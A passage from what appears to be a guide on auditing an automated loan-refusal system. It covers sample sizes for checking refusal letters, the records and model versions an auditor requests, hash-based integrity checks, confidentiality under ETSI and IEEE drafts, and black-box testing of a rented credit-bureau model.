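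The largest improvement for checking individual letters comes from being able to rerun past decisions. The auditor can then test each letter by itself, without needing any similar applicants, so the number of letters no longer depends on the number of features. Suppose the auditor picks refusals at random, reruns them and finds no false letters. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all letters are false, they need a sample of *n* where

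$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

The smallest such *n* is 299. If the consumer group had only letters, it might need more than 131,000 of them to find one person it could use to check a single rule.

A clean sample of 299 can still miss a serious problem in a small group. If self-employed applicants receive 1% of all letters and half of those are false, the overall rate of false letters from this group is only 0.5%. The auditor should therefore sample separately from groups that the system may handle differently and from refusals that came from policy rules.

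For the loan software, an auditor should ask for at least the following:

- a random sample of refusals that the auditor draws, because the bank could otherwise choose its best letters
- each applicant's original documents, the figures the document reader extracted, the score, the threshold and the result of every policy rule
- the versions of the models, the rules and the letter program that the bank used for each decision, in a form that still runs
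- permission to submit test applications to the whole system, including pairs that differ in one detail
- the bank's own test results, including failures, and the material needed to repeat the tests
- the reviewers' notes and the share of refusals they overturned
- time with the people who built the system

The auditor also needs to know that the records are genuine. A bank that has updated its scoring model could supply the new version by mistake, and the rerun would then explain the new model's output instead of the original decision. ETSI recommends integrity checks such as cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if anyone alters a file. If the bank logs the model's hash with each decision, the auditor can confirm that the supplied file is the one that produced the score. Ideally, the bank would send each hash to an outside party on the day of the decision, since it could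 otherwise replace both the file and the hash.

Talking to developers is useful but hard to standardise. Winikoff and colleagues suggest recording how quickly developers respond and whether they might be reluctant to reveal weaknesses. An auditor should probably speak to them before choosing the samples, because they often know which cases the system handles badly.

### Confidentiality

Suppliers can reasonably limit who sees the material on this list to protect trade secrets and customers' personal data, but they shouldn't withhold it from the auditor. In an informative annex, which isn't binding, ETSI says it would be reasonable to expect a high-risk system that has to undergo a conformity assessment to be "fully open, at least to the assessors". ETSI also borrows a principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A scoring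 model should therefore be safe even when people understand how it works.

IEEE's draft similarly lets certifiers see information that doesn't have to go to the applicant. At the lowest level, they see documents showing how the designer tested the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests, including the composition and origin of the training data for systems that learn.

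If a credit bureau still refuses to let an auditor inspect the model it rents to a bank, the auditor can test the model through its inputs and outputs and check the rest of the bank's system. The audit report should state which conclusions rest on tests of the complete system, which rest on the bureau's documents, and which questions the auditor couldn't answer. If the bank wants a better report, it can make access for auditors a condition of its next contract with the bureau.
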